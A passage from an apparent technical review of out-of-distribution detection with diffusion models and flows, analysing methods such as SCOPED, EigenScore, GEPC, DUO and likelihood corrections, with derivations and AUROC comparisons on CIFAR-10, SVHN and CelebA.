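For other distributions the two tests differ, and T need not be close to 1 for each individual sample. If a Gaussian has a different variance in each direction, T is a weighted average of the squared standardised coordinates, with weights proportional to 1/variance. The directions in which the images vary least then dominate it. And if the base model learnt from other images, as in Barkley and colleagues' vision experiments, even the averages of the numerator and denominator need not agree on ID data. The detector therefore never assumes that T should be 1. For one image, it

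1. adds noise at two levels, one very light and one moderate;
2. runs the network at each level to obtain the score function;
3. estimates κ by multiplying the matrix of derivatives of s by a random vector v and taking the dot product of the result with v, which gives the sum of the diagonal entries on average;
4. computes T, evaluates its density under a kernel density estimate fitted to ID images, and takes the negative logarithm;
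5. keeps the larger of the two results as the OOD score.

In practice the detector also multiplies T by +1 or −1, according to the sign of the sum of the score function's components. This factor adds information, roughly whether the network's correction would brighten or darken the image as a whole. Barkley and colleagues describe it as resolving an ambiguity of sign, but the squared length and κ are both well defined without it. In the Gaussian example, x and −x are equally typical, yet one gets a value near 1 and the other near −1. The density estimate can accommodate both values with two peaks. The factor raised the average AUROC over 25 combinations of noise levels from 0.810 to 0.842.

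### Leading eigenvalues of the posterior covariance

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each one. Its mean is the ideal guess D, and its covariance matrix describes how widely the possibilities spread around D. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the variance along the direction of greatest uncertainty. In a noisy face, this might be the direction that changes a closed mouth into an open one.

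Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the leading eigenvalues as an OOD score. They rely on the Miyasawa identity,

Cov[x | x_t] = (β_t²/α_t) ∂D/∂x_t,

which says that the model is uncertain where a small change to the noisy image causes a large change in the guess. For a 32×32 colour image, the matrix of derivatives has over nine million entries, so the detector never writes it down. For one image and one noise level, it

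1. adds noise and picks a few random directions v;
2. moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each v and computes the response [D(x_t + cv) − D(x_t − cv)]/2c, where c is small;
3. makes the responses perpendicular to each other, scales them to length one, and uses them as the new directions;
4. repeats the last two steps, which turns the directions towards those in which the guess responds most;
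5. multiplies the lengths of the final responses by β_t²/α_t to get the eigenvalues, and adds the three largest.

The detector does this for several random draws of noise and usually at several noise levels. It then standardises the result at each level using the mean and standard deviation for ID images, and adds up the standardised results.

EigenScore measures something quite different from SCOPED. If the model has learnt a Gaussian, D is a linear function of the noisy image, so its derivative is the same everywhere and every image gets the same eigenvalues. EigenScore would then miss all outliers, including those SCOPED detects most easily. It needs a distribution with some non-Gaussian structure, such as separate clusters.

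Shoushtari and colleagues keep only the leading eigenvalues because of a false lemma, which says that all the eigenvalues approach the noise variance σ² as the noise grows. This would bury the smaller ones in noise. But for a Gaussian with variance 1 and α_t = 1, the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + σ²), which approaches 1 rather than σ². In general, as Javid and colleagues prove for mixtures of Gaussians, the posterior covariance approaches the covariance of the ID data, because pure noise carries no information about the image. At very high noise, every image therefore gets the same eigenvalues, so they cannot distinguish one image from another. This justifies avoiding high noise levels but not discarding the smaller eigenvalues.

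### Broken symmetries

GEPC stands for group-equivariant posterior consistency. Suppose that ID images are as probable as their mirror images. The ideal score function must then have the same symmetry, so that mirroring a noisy image mirrors its score. A network learns this approximately in the region where its training images lie, while training has little control over its behaviour elsewhere. The detector measures the violation,

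R_t(x_t, g) = ‖P_g⁻¹ s(P_g x_t, t) − s(x_t, t)‖²,

where P_g is a transformation such as a flip, a rotation or a shift that wraps around the edges. For one image, it adds noise, transforms the noisy image, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output, and compares this with the output for the untransformed image. It averages R_t over transformations and noise levels, and calibrates the result on ID images. The same comparison, done pixel by pixel, gives a map of where the symmetry fails.

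*GEPC* motivates this with a Gaussian that has mean μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The average squared length of its score function is d/σ² whatever the mean, so score norms cannot detect a shift of the mean. If the transformations are "do nothing" and "reverse all signs", the average violation is 2‖μ‖²/σ⁴, which does depend on the mean. However, this example compares the score functions of two distributions, whereas a detector must compare two images using one network. For this Gaussian the violation is the same for every x, so a model that had learnt it perfectly would give ID images and outliers identical values.

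The paper also derives bounds on the average violation. The lower bound for outliers simplifies to (√B − √Δ)², where B measures the asymmetry of the outliers' distribution and Δ measures how much the network's errors change under the transformations. Raising B or Δ alone eventually makes the bound large, but raising both together can leave it at zero. A network that was exactly symmetric everywhere would have no violations, even on very asymmetric outliers. GEPC therefore depends on the network losing its symmetry away from the ID data, which is plausible, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

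### Must an ID denoiser make larger errors on outliers?

DDPM-OOD, LMD and the single-pass error all assume that reconstruction is worse for outliers. Shoushtari and colleagues offer what looks like a proof for the single-pass error. Let D_p be the best possible denoiser for the ID distribution p, and D_q the best possible one for an outlier distribution q. Starting from the KL divergence between p and q, they arrive at the inequality

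error of D_p on outliers ≥ error of D_q on outliers,

and conclude that D_p makes larger errors, on average, on outliers than on ID data.

The inequality holds because D_q is the best denoiser for the outliers. But it compares two denoisers on the same outliers, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on ID data and outliers. A small example shows that this difference matters. Suppose each "image" is a single number drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian, with variance 1 for ID data and 0.25 for outliers, and the noise has variance 1. The best ID denoiser halves the noisy number, and the best outlier denoiser divides it by five.

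| Denoiser | Average squared error on ID numbers | Average squared error on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ID numbers | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Best for outliers | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The inequality compares the two entries in the right-hand column, and it holds because 0.31 is larger than 0.20. A detector instead compares the two entries in the top row, where the ID denoiser makes smaller errors on the outliers. The outliers are all close to zero, so pulling a noisy number towards zero works even better for them than for the ID numbers.

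Javid and colleagues give the correct accounting in their first proposition. The difference that matters to a detector is a sum of two parts:

(error of D_p on outliers) − (error of D_p on ID data) = B(t) + M(t),

B(t) = (error of D_q on outliers) − (error of D_p on ID data),

M(t) = (β_t⁴/α_t²) × average over noisy outliers of ‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖².

p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy ID images and noisy outliers. M(t) is the mismatch between the two score functions, and by Tweedie's formula it equals the average squared distance between the guesses of D_p and D_q. It is also the gap in the inequality above, so it is never negative. B(t) compares how hard each dataset is for its own best denoiser and can have either sign. In the example, the total is 0.31 − 0.50 = −0.19, which is the sum of B = −0.30 and M = 0.11.

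To prove this, we write the error of D_p on an outlier as x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because D_q is the mean of the outliers that could have produced the noisy image. This leaves the squared error of D_q plus the squared distance between the two guesses. Subtracting the squared error of D_p on ID data gives B(t) + M(t).

Javid and colleagues also measured both parts on real images, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as the outliers. They chose these pairs because reconstruction error is most strongly reversed for them. To estimate the mismatch, they used a second denoiser trained on SVHN, which a working detector would not have. SVHN's house numbers were much easier to denoise than the CIFAR images, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that difference. The sum of the measured parts matched the observed gap to within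 8.3%, even though trained networks are not perfect denoisers.

This is the likelihood reversal again, since a diffusion model's NLL is built from denoising errors and will also be low for a dataset that is easy enough to denoise. The weakness of flows on simple images probably has the same origin as that of diffusion models on easily denoised ones, since smooth areas are easy both to encode and to restore. The effect is especially crude at the highest noise levels, where D_p returns the average ID image whatever its input, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance from that average. Low-contrast outliers whose average resembles that of the ID data will therefore have small errors.

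### Two sheets and a midplane

EigenScore takes a further step from error to covariance, arguing that if errors rise on outliers, the posterior variance must rise too. This argument relies on the average squared error of D_p being equal to the average total posterior variance, which is true only for ID data. The variance describes the range of clean ID images that are possible under the model, while the error on an outlier is the distance to an image that may be outside that range.

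A constructed example from Javid and colleagues separates error from variance. The ID data lie on two parallel sheets, half on each, at distances +m and −m from a plane midway between them. The outliers lie on that midplane and vary along it exactly as the ID data vary along the sheets. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the sheets matters. If the noisy value of that coordinate is y, the ID denoiser's guess is

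m tanh(α_t m y/β_t²),

and the posterior variance is m² minus the square of the guess. When y is far from zero relative to the noise, one sheet is much more probable and the guess lies close to it. When y is near zero, either sheet is possible and the guess lies between them, on the midplane, where no ID point can be.

The next table gives the averages for m = 1 and α_t = 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error, ID | Error, outliers | Posterior variance, ID | Posterior variance, outliers |
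|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

With heavy noise, the denoiser cannot recover which sheet a point came from, so it places the point near the midplane. The outliers started near there and the ID points did not, so the ID points get larger errors than the outliers, the reverse of what a detector needs. With light noise, the denoiser restores most ID points accurately to the correct sheet but pulls the outliers away from the midplane, so the outliers get the larger errors.

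The posterior variance is higher for outliers in both rows, and Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every noise level between the two extremes. Noisy outliers fall near the midplane, where the choice between the sheets is most uncertain, more often than noisy ID points do. With heavy noise the difference is tiny (0.83 against 0.80), although averaging over many draws of noise would make it visible in this idealised setting. A score based only on the leading eigenvalues also misses the uncertainty between the sheets unless it exceeds some of the uncertainty along them.

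A full sampling run, as in DDPM-OOD, does not escape the reversal. Under heavy noise it ends on one of the two sheets, more or less at random. An outlier is then always at distance 1 from its reconstruction, for a squared error of 1. An ID point returns to its own sheet half the time, with no error, and lands on the other sheet half the time, at distance 2 and a squared error of 4. Its average is 2, twice that of the outliers. (DDPM-OOD uses perceptual differences rather than squared errors, so this is an analogy and not a prediction for real images.)

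The example favours posterior variance because its outliers lie between the groups of ID data. Posterior variance fails for an outlier beyond one of the sheets, such as one at a distance of 3 from the midplane with the light noise of the second row. Almost all the posterior probability is on the nearer sheet, so the posterior variance is almost zero, lower than for ID data. A detector that looks for high variance would rate this outlier as more typical than ID data. Reconstruction error detects it easily, because the denoiser's estimate is 2 away from the true position and the squared error is about 4. So Shoushtari and colleagues' claim that posterior covariance rises on outliers does not hold in general, and neither does the claim about errors.

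### Combining error with sensitivity

DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues built on this analysis, uses both kinds of information. It takes the single-pass reconstruction error at several noise levels and adds a measure of sensitivity, though it reads the sensitivity from an intermediate layer of the network and not from the final guess. Let φ(x_t) be the list of values in that layer. For one image and one noise level, the detector

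1. adds noise and draws 32 random directions v_j of length one;
2. computes the responses r_j = [φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)]/2δ, with δ = 0.1;
3. stacks the 32 responses as the rows of a matrix R and adds the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ.

Unlike EigenScore, it does not refine the directions in repeated rounds, so all the passes can run in parallel. It combines the sensitivities from three noise levels, standardises them and the reconstruction error on ID calibration images to get z_J and z_R, and computes the OOD score

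S = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J,

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that it sets from ID data.

Reconstruction error can improve this score even when it is reversed. Suppose that outliers raise z_J by 1 on average and lower z_R by 0.2, and that z_J and z_R have a correlation of −0.6 on ID images. With γ = 0.3, outliers raise S by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.64. The standard deviation of S on ID images is only 0.57, because the fluctuations of z_J and z_R partly cancel. Outliers are then 1.12 standard deviations above the ID mean, compared with 1 for sensitivity alone. Javid and colleagues observed such an improvement on one of their reversed pairs. However, they fix the sign of the weight in advance, and with too large a γ the reversed error would make the score worse.

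Measuring sensitivity at an intermediate layer can help because later layers can cancel a useful response. In the two-sheet model, a layer might hold the probability that a point came from the upper sheet, which changes fastest near the midplane, so the layer's sensitivity is higher for outliers. When the sheets are well separated, ID points seldom fall near the midplane, so a network could flatten its final output there with little loss of accuracy on ID data. The output would then lose the signal, but the intermediate layer would keep it. Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. With SVHN images as the outliers, sensitivity at the better intermediate layers was higher on the outliers than on the ID images, while sensitivity at the output was about the same on both or lower on the outliers.

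The theory does not cover DUO as implemented. The Miyasawa identity connects sensitivity to posterior covariance only at the output of an ideal denoiser, and Javid and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify what a given layer of a trained network computes. DUO selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies of themselves. This choice assumes that a layer that responds to upside-down animals and vehicles will also respond to house numbers or faces.

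## Do the corrections made for flows also work on diffusion likelihoods?

A diffusion model's likelihood fails on the same tests as a flow's. Using diffusion NLL, Heng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.091 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.990 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, close to the 0.064 and 0.990 that Morningstar and colleagues measured for Glow.

The NLL here is the negative ELBO, so the fault could lie in the bound rather than the likelihood. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, computed the likelihood itself by following the deterministic path from image to noise, and got AUROCs of 0.064 and 0.996. Taking smaller steps along the path made the likelihoods more accurate but did not change the order of the datasets. They also replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with images generated by the diffusion model, and the AUROC against SVHN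 fell to 0.000. The model gives nearly every house number a higher likelihood than nearly everything it generates. A poor fit to CIFAR-10 cannot explain this, because the generated images come from the model's own distribution.

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, trained a Glow and a diffusion model on each of four datasets and compared the likelihoods of all four test sets. In both families, the training data had surprisingly little effect on which datasets were most likely. Their diffusion likelihood covers only the last denoising step, where the noise is very light. They also point out a weakness of any model's density, which is that it depends on how the data are represented. Describing the same images by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue changes the log-likelihood by 0.18 bits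 per dimension for some CIFAR-10 images and by 1.76 for others. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the original Glow experiment was 1.08, so a change of colour coordinates could be enough to reorder images.

### Subtracting compressed length

Input complexity needs only an NLL and a compressor, so it applies directly to diffusion models. Heng and colleagues tried it on their diffusion NLL. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied it to a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model and learns a deterministic path from Gaussian noise to images.

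| Test | Diffusion, NLL | Diffusion, NLL minus compressed size | Flow matching, NLL | Flow matching, NLL minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
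| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.884 |

The subtraction fixes the diffusion model's result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but ruins its result on the reverse test, SVHN vs CIFAR-10. Across all 12 of Heng and colleagues' tests, it lowers the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.451.

To see how this can happen, count how many more bits an average CIFAR-10 image needs than an average SVHN image. Call the difference G_C under the model trained on CIFAR-10, G_S under the model trained on SVHN, and D under the compressor. When SVHN supplies the outliers, their average OOD score exceeds that of the ID images by

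D − G_C,

so the compressor's gap has to be larger than the model's. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, the excess is

G_S − D,

so the compressor's gap has to be smaller than the model's. The correction works in both directions only if G_C < D < G_S.

Training on a dataset reduces the number of bits needed to encode its images, so G_S is larger than G_C. In the example of the frog and the house number, G_C was 3,300 bits and G_S was 4,500, but D was 5,100, which is outside the range between them. The range is narrow when the training data has little influence on the likelihoods, which Dauncey and colleagues found in diffusion models as well as in Glow. Nothing in the method keeps D inside the range, because the compressor's output doesn't depend on either model.

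Multiplying the compressed size by a weight could bring it into the range. In the example, any weight between 0.65 and 0.88 would work. Kamkari and colleagues tried several weights on a flow and found that those that helped on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN hurt results on tests where the raw likelihood already worked. With the best weights they found, the method scored 0.835 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.771 on the reverse, but identifying those weights requires outliers.

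The diffusion figures in the table probably have a further problem. Compressed size seems to have outweighed the likelihood in the corrected scores, perhaps because the two terms were on different scales. If a score depends only on the image and not on the model, swapping the two datasets turns an AUROC of p into exactly 1 − p. The corrected diffusion AUROCs fit this pattern, since 0.921 and 0.080 add up to 1.001, 0.516 and 0.485 to 1.001, and 0.972 and 0.028 to 1.000. Serrà and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.077 for compressed size alone on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which becomes 0.923 with the sign reversed, almost the same as the 0.921 here. Heng and colleagues took the code for this baseline from another project because the original authors had not released any.

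Bomatter and colleagues expressed both terms in bits per dimension, and their sums are well away from 1, so the likelihood does contribute. Their results are more moderate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but include two severe failures with CelebA as ID data. On CelebA vs SVHN, the ranking is already reversed, and the subtraction makes it worse. The compressor's gap is apparently too small to cancel the model's. Removing the variation that likelihood and compressed size share would then only make the wrong order more consistent.

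### A likelihood ratio inside one model

Ren and colleagues had to train a second model to estimate the contribution of backgrounds. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, get both terms of the likelihood ratio from one diffusion model. They observed that simple images have especially small denoising errors when the noise is light, whether or not the images are in-distribution, so these errors can replace the second model.

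Let L_all be the model's average error over all noise levels and L_low the average over the levels below a cut-off k, out of T levels in total. The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio is L_low − L_all, and a low value marks an outlier, so the OOD score is

L_all − L_low.

Goodier and Campbell use absolute errors instead of squared ones, hoping for a tighter fit to the training data. They also weight each noise level by 0.5 + t/T, which gives heavier noise more influence.

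The formula does more than remove the light-noise terms. L_all is itself a mixture of L_low and L_high, the average error above the cut-off, so the OOD score equals

(1 − k/T)(L_high − L_low).

(The algorithm they ran combines several passes slightly differently in L_low, so this is exact only for the formula.) A small error at light noise therefore counts as evidence that an image is an outlier. Suppose a model is trained on images of animals and vehicles, with the cut-off halfway. In this invented example, a frog has an error of 0.30 at light noise and 0.10 at heavy noise, for an OOD score of −0.10. A house number has errors of 0.18 and 0.08, for a score of −0.05. The detector correctly rates the house number as more likely to be an outlier, although the model denoises it better at both levels.

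With a model trained on house numbers, a house number might have errors of 0.16 and 0.06, and a frog 0.32 and 0.14. The scores are then −0.05 and −0.09, so the frog looks more familiar. Goodier and Campbell did not run reversed tests, but Kamkari and colleagues did, after adapting the ratio to their own diffusion model. The adapted ratio scored 0.829 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but only 0.326 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where the raw likelihood scored 0.996.

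The original experiments used 1,000 random test images from each dataset and five cut-offs.

| OOD score | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full ELBO | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| Ratio, k/T = 1/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Ratio, k/T = 1/3 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Ratio, k/T = 1/5 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Ratio, k/T = 1/10 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Ratio, k/T = 1/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The first row is hard to believe. An AUROC of 0.941 would mean that the uncorrected diffusion likelihood detects SVHN with little difficulty, but other teams measured 0.064 and 0.091. The 0.941 also contradicts the paper's own plots, in which SVHN images have smaller errors than CIFAR-10 images under the CIFAR-10 model. Goodier and Campbell's poster also describes CIFAR-10 as having the higher NLL, whether it is ID or OOD.

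A reversed sign would explain both figures in the row. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.216 and 0.059, close to the 0.240 and 0.064 that Kamkari and colleagues measured for the same two tests. If the sign is reversed, the ratio improves on the likelihood by far more than the paper reports. But flagging images with small errors would then score 0.941 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, so the ratio would add only about 0.02 to that rule, which treats simple images as outliers.

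Goodier and Campbell compared their best cut-off for each dataset pair, a choice that depends on the outliers, with published results for older detectors.

| Detector | Base model | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio | Diffusion | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | 0.997 | 0.912 |
| Input complexity, FLIF | PixelCNN++ | 0.967 | 0.929 |
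| Input complexity, FLIF | Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Density of states | Glow | not given | 0.973 |
| WAIC | Ensemble | 0.766 | 1.000 |
| Local autoregressive ratio | Two autoregressive models | 1.000 | 0.969 |

The last detector divides the likelihood from an ordinary autoregressive model by the likelihood from one that learns only local features. This detector and density of states on Glow do about as well as the diffusion ratio. With 1,000 images per dataset, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.96 is about 0.004, so the differences among the three are too small to be meaningful. The comparison shows that a likelihood ratio can work on a diffusion model in the direction it was designed for, but it gives no evidence that diffusion models do better than the older models.

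### Typicality on diffusion models

A typicality test is two-sided, so it should at least not fail on simple images in the same way. In *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) applied the test to a cascaded diffusion model, which generates a coarse image and then adds finer detail with further models. The likelihood of a cascade is usually intractable because many combinations of intermediate images could lead to the same result. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting each image into coarse and fine parts with a volume-preserving transformation, such as a wavelet transform. The log-likelihood of the image is then the sum of the log-likelihoods of its parts, and each diffusion model gives a bound on one of them.

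With CIFAR-10 as ID data and one image tested at a time, the wavelet version scored 0.74 on SVHN and 1.0 on each of the two other outlier sets, for a reported average of 0.92. But those two sets are extremely easy, because almost any two-sided test will catch both. One consists of random noise, which has a very low likelihood. The other, according to the appendix, is a single image with every pixel set to zero, and constant images have very high likelihoods. The older typicality test in the same table also scores 1.0 on each.

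SVHN is thus the only informative outlier set, and 0.74 is higher than the 0.46 the paper lists for the older test but lower than the 0.870 that Morningstar and colleagues measured for the single-image test on Glow. A better likelihood evidently does not guarantee better detection, since the cascaded model has an NLL of 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.35 for Glow. Part of the shortfall may be noise in the estimate, because Li and colleagues computed the bound from only 20 random samples per image and found that more samples improved detection.

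Typicality did slightly better on the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, scoring 0.790 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.954 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. It failed on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, scoring 0.421, because the likelihoods of faces fall in the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range. Density of states, the most reliable correction on Glow, was hardly any better, scoring 0.802, 0.984 and 0.432 on the same three tests. The raw likelihood was also much weaker on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA than on Glow (0.496 vs 0.914), so different handling of the face images may account for some of the drop. WAIC failed again, scoring 0.332 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with an ensemble of five.

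Combining the likelihood with other statistics may still help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), diffusion likelihoods worked on eight of nine test sets but made the ninth, which contained simple molecular interactions, look familiar. Adding geometric features of the path from data to noise corrected this. SCOPED replaces the likelihood with the ratio of score norm to curvature, which *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a typicality signal.

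Bomatter and colleagues' detector examines the noise vector that the model assigns to an image. If the image is ID, the vector's 3,072 entries should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic measures how far the entries depart from the Gaussian bell shape, and another looks for repeating patterns among them. The detector ranks both against ID calibration images and uses the higher rank. This is stricter than the Gaussian-shell test, which checks only the vector's length. The detector scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, 0.986 on the reverse and 0.671 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Its main weakness is again simple images. Large plain backgrounds remain visible in the noise vector, so the detector flags images that have them, even those from CIFAR-10.

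### Pairing the likelihood with intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues build on the same fact as the typicality test, that a model almost never generates images from a high-density region if its volume is tiny. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in three dimensions. The ID cluster is a flat disc with standard deviations of 1, 1 and ε. The outlier cluster is a thin needle with standard deviations of 1, ε and ε, and it contains only a fraction δ of the probability. The density at the centre of a cluster is proportional to its probability divided by the product of its standard deviations. If ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0001, this ratio is about 100,000 for the disc and 1,000,000 for the needle. The needle's density is therefore ten times as high, even though only one sample in 10,000 comes from it.

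The disc and the needle differ in local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions one can move in while staying where the model concentrates its probability. It is two for the disc and one for the needle. Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag an image if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension is low. The dimension check should catch simple outliers, and the likelihood check should catch complex ones.

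To estimate the dimension for a flow, they take the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images and count its singular values above a cut-off τ. Each corresponds to a direction in which changing the noise appreciably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add very light noise to the image several thousand times and compute the score function each time. The resulting vectors point back towards the region where the data lie, so they span the directions that lead away from it. They count these directions by the number of singular values above τ, then subtract the count from 3,072 to get the dimension. To set τ without using outliers, they choose the value that makes the model's average dimension on 80 training images match an estimate from neighbouring training images. The choice of τ matters a lot for the flow, which scores 0.730 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with a very small fixed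 τ and 0.936 with the matched one.

The flows are spline flows, which Kamkari and colleagues preferred because their Glow models generated images with visible artefacts. The last row averages all 20 tests among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA and TinyImageNet.

| Test | Flow, likelihood | Flow, with dimension | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
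| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.878 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Average of 20 tests | 0.615 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.809 |

Unlike the subtraction and the ratio, this correction fixes CIFAR-10 vs SVHN without harming performance on the reverse test. However, the way AUROC is computed guarantees part of this result. A detector with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues use the one that catches the most outliers, which they can find only because they know which test images are outliers. If one of the two measurements is useless on a test, the best setting doesn't use it.

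This seems to be what happened. On the diffusion model, low dimension alone scores 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.005 on the reverse, while likelihood alone scores 0.064 and 0.996. Together they score 0.944 and 0.996, matching the better score each time. A developer without example outliers could divide the permitted false alarms equally between the two thresholds, but would then catch fewer outliers than these figures suggest.

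Both families have the same advantage, so comparing them is still informative. This is the closest available to a controlled comparison, because both were tested with the same datasets, image size and decision rule. The two families are almost level on average both before and after the correction, and diffusion is ahead on 11 of the 20 tests and behind on eight. The largest difference is on CelebA vs SVHN, where the flow does better. This may be because the diffusion estimate of dimension differs from those of established estimators on image datasets. Kamkari and colleagues found that their diffusion models produced markedly better images than their flows but were not better detectors.

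## Which side does better on far shifts?

Heng and colleagues compared the two groups in one table when they introduced DiffPath. The table covers density of states (DoS), WAIC, typicality and the likelihood ratio, all on Glow, and the diffusion detectors MSMA, DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath. They conclude that DiffPath, with an average AUROC of 0.931, is comparable to MSMA and outperforms the rest. The closest Glow detector is DoS, with a published average of 0.928.

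### Averages over the same tests

The two averages cover different tests. DiffPath's covers 12 pairs, in which CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as ID data against CIFAR-100, Textures and the other two. The Glow detectors have no results for Textures, so their averages cover nine pairs. DiffPath's scores on Textures (0.923, 0.981 and 0.999) raise its average.

DiffPath's 12 AUROCs add up to 11.167. Removing the three Textures pairs, and then the near shift CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (0.590), gives

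- 12 pairs: 11.167 / 12 = 0.931
- nine shared pairs: (11.167 − 2.903) / 9 = 8.264 / 9 = 0.918
- eight far pairs: (8.264 − 0.590) / 8 = 7.674 / 8 = 0.959

The next table shows the same calculation for the other detectors, including SCOPED, which Barkley and colleagues tested on the nine shared pairs. They copied the baseline results from Heng and colleagues and used the same face-trained diffusion model as in the DiffPath row.

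| Detector | Base model | Published average | Nine shared pairs | Eight far pairs | Lowest far result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | Glow | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 0.949, CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
| MSMA | Diffusion | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.910, CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
| DiffPath | Diffusion | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.959 | 0.897, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA |
| SCOPED | Diffusion | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.945 | 0.814, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
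| LMD | Diffusion | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.557, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA |
| Typicality | Glow | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.868 | 0.634, CelebA vs CIFAR-10 |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.390, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
| WAIC | Five Glows | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 0.139, CelebA vs SVHN |
| Likelihood ratio | Glow | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.028, CelebA vs SVHN |

On average across the shared pairs, DoS matches MSMA and does slightly better than DiffPath. Neither of the newer detectors, DiffPath and SCOPED, improves on DoS and MSMA, which both date from 2020. SCOPED does not have the highest AUROC on any of the nine pairs, though its main advantage is that it needs little compute. DiffPath also has a practical advantage, since one base model serves every ID dataset, whereas DoS and MSMA need a new model for each.

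### How secure is the order?

The differences among the top three are too small to establish a winner. The DoS row matches the SVM version of the detector in the original paper by Morningstar and colleagues. Their kernel density version averages 0.956 on the eight far pairs, which would put DoS just behind DiffPath. So changing the density estimate makes more difference than switching from DoS on Glow to DiffPath.

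The results also come from three teams. Morningstar and colleagues ran all the Glow detectors in the table, including their own DoS. Heng and colleagues ran their own DiffPath and the three older diffusion detectors, while Barkley and colleagues ran only their own SCOPED. Researchers tend to know their own method best, which may favour DoS, DiffPath and SCOPED. MSMA's result is perhaps the most impressive in this respect, because Heng and colleagues ran it while proposing DiffPath as a rival.

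Five of the eight far pairs involve CelebA, whose larger images have to be resized, and teams can resize them differently. The other three are CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and SVHN vs CIFAR-100. On these, the kernel version of DoS averages 0.982, MSMA 0.971 and the SVM version of DoS 0.961. Typicality (0.935), DiffPath (0.934) and LMD (0.931) are nearly equal, and SCOPED scores 0.915. Leaving out CelebA reverses the order of the two DoS versions, and typicality no longer looks much weaker than DiffPath, but DoS and MSMA still lead.

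### Where each detector fails

When the type of outlier isn't known in advance, a detector's worst results matter as well as its average. DoS scores at least 0.949 on every far pair, MSMA at least 0.910 and DiffPath at least 0.897. Most of the other detectors are close to useless on at least one far pair.

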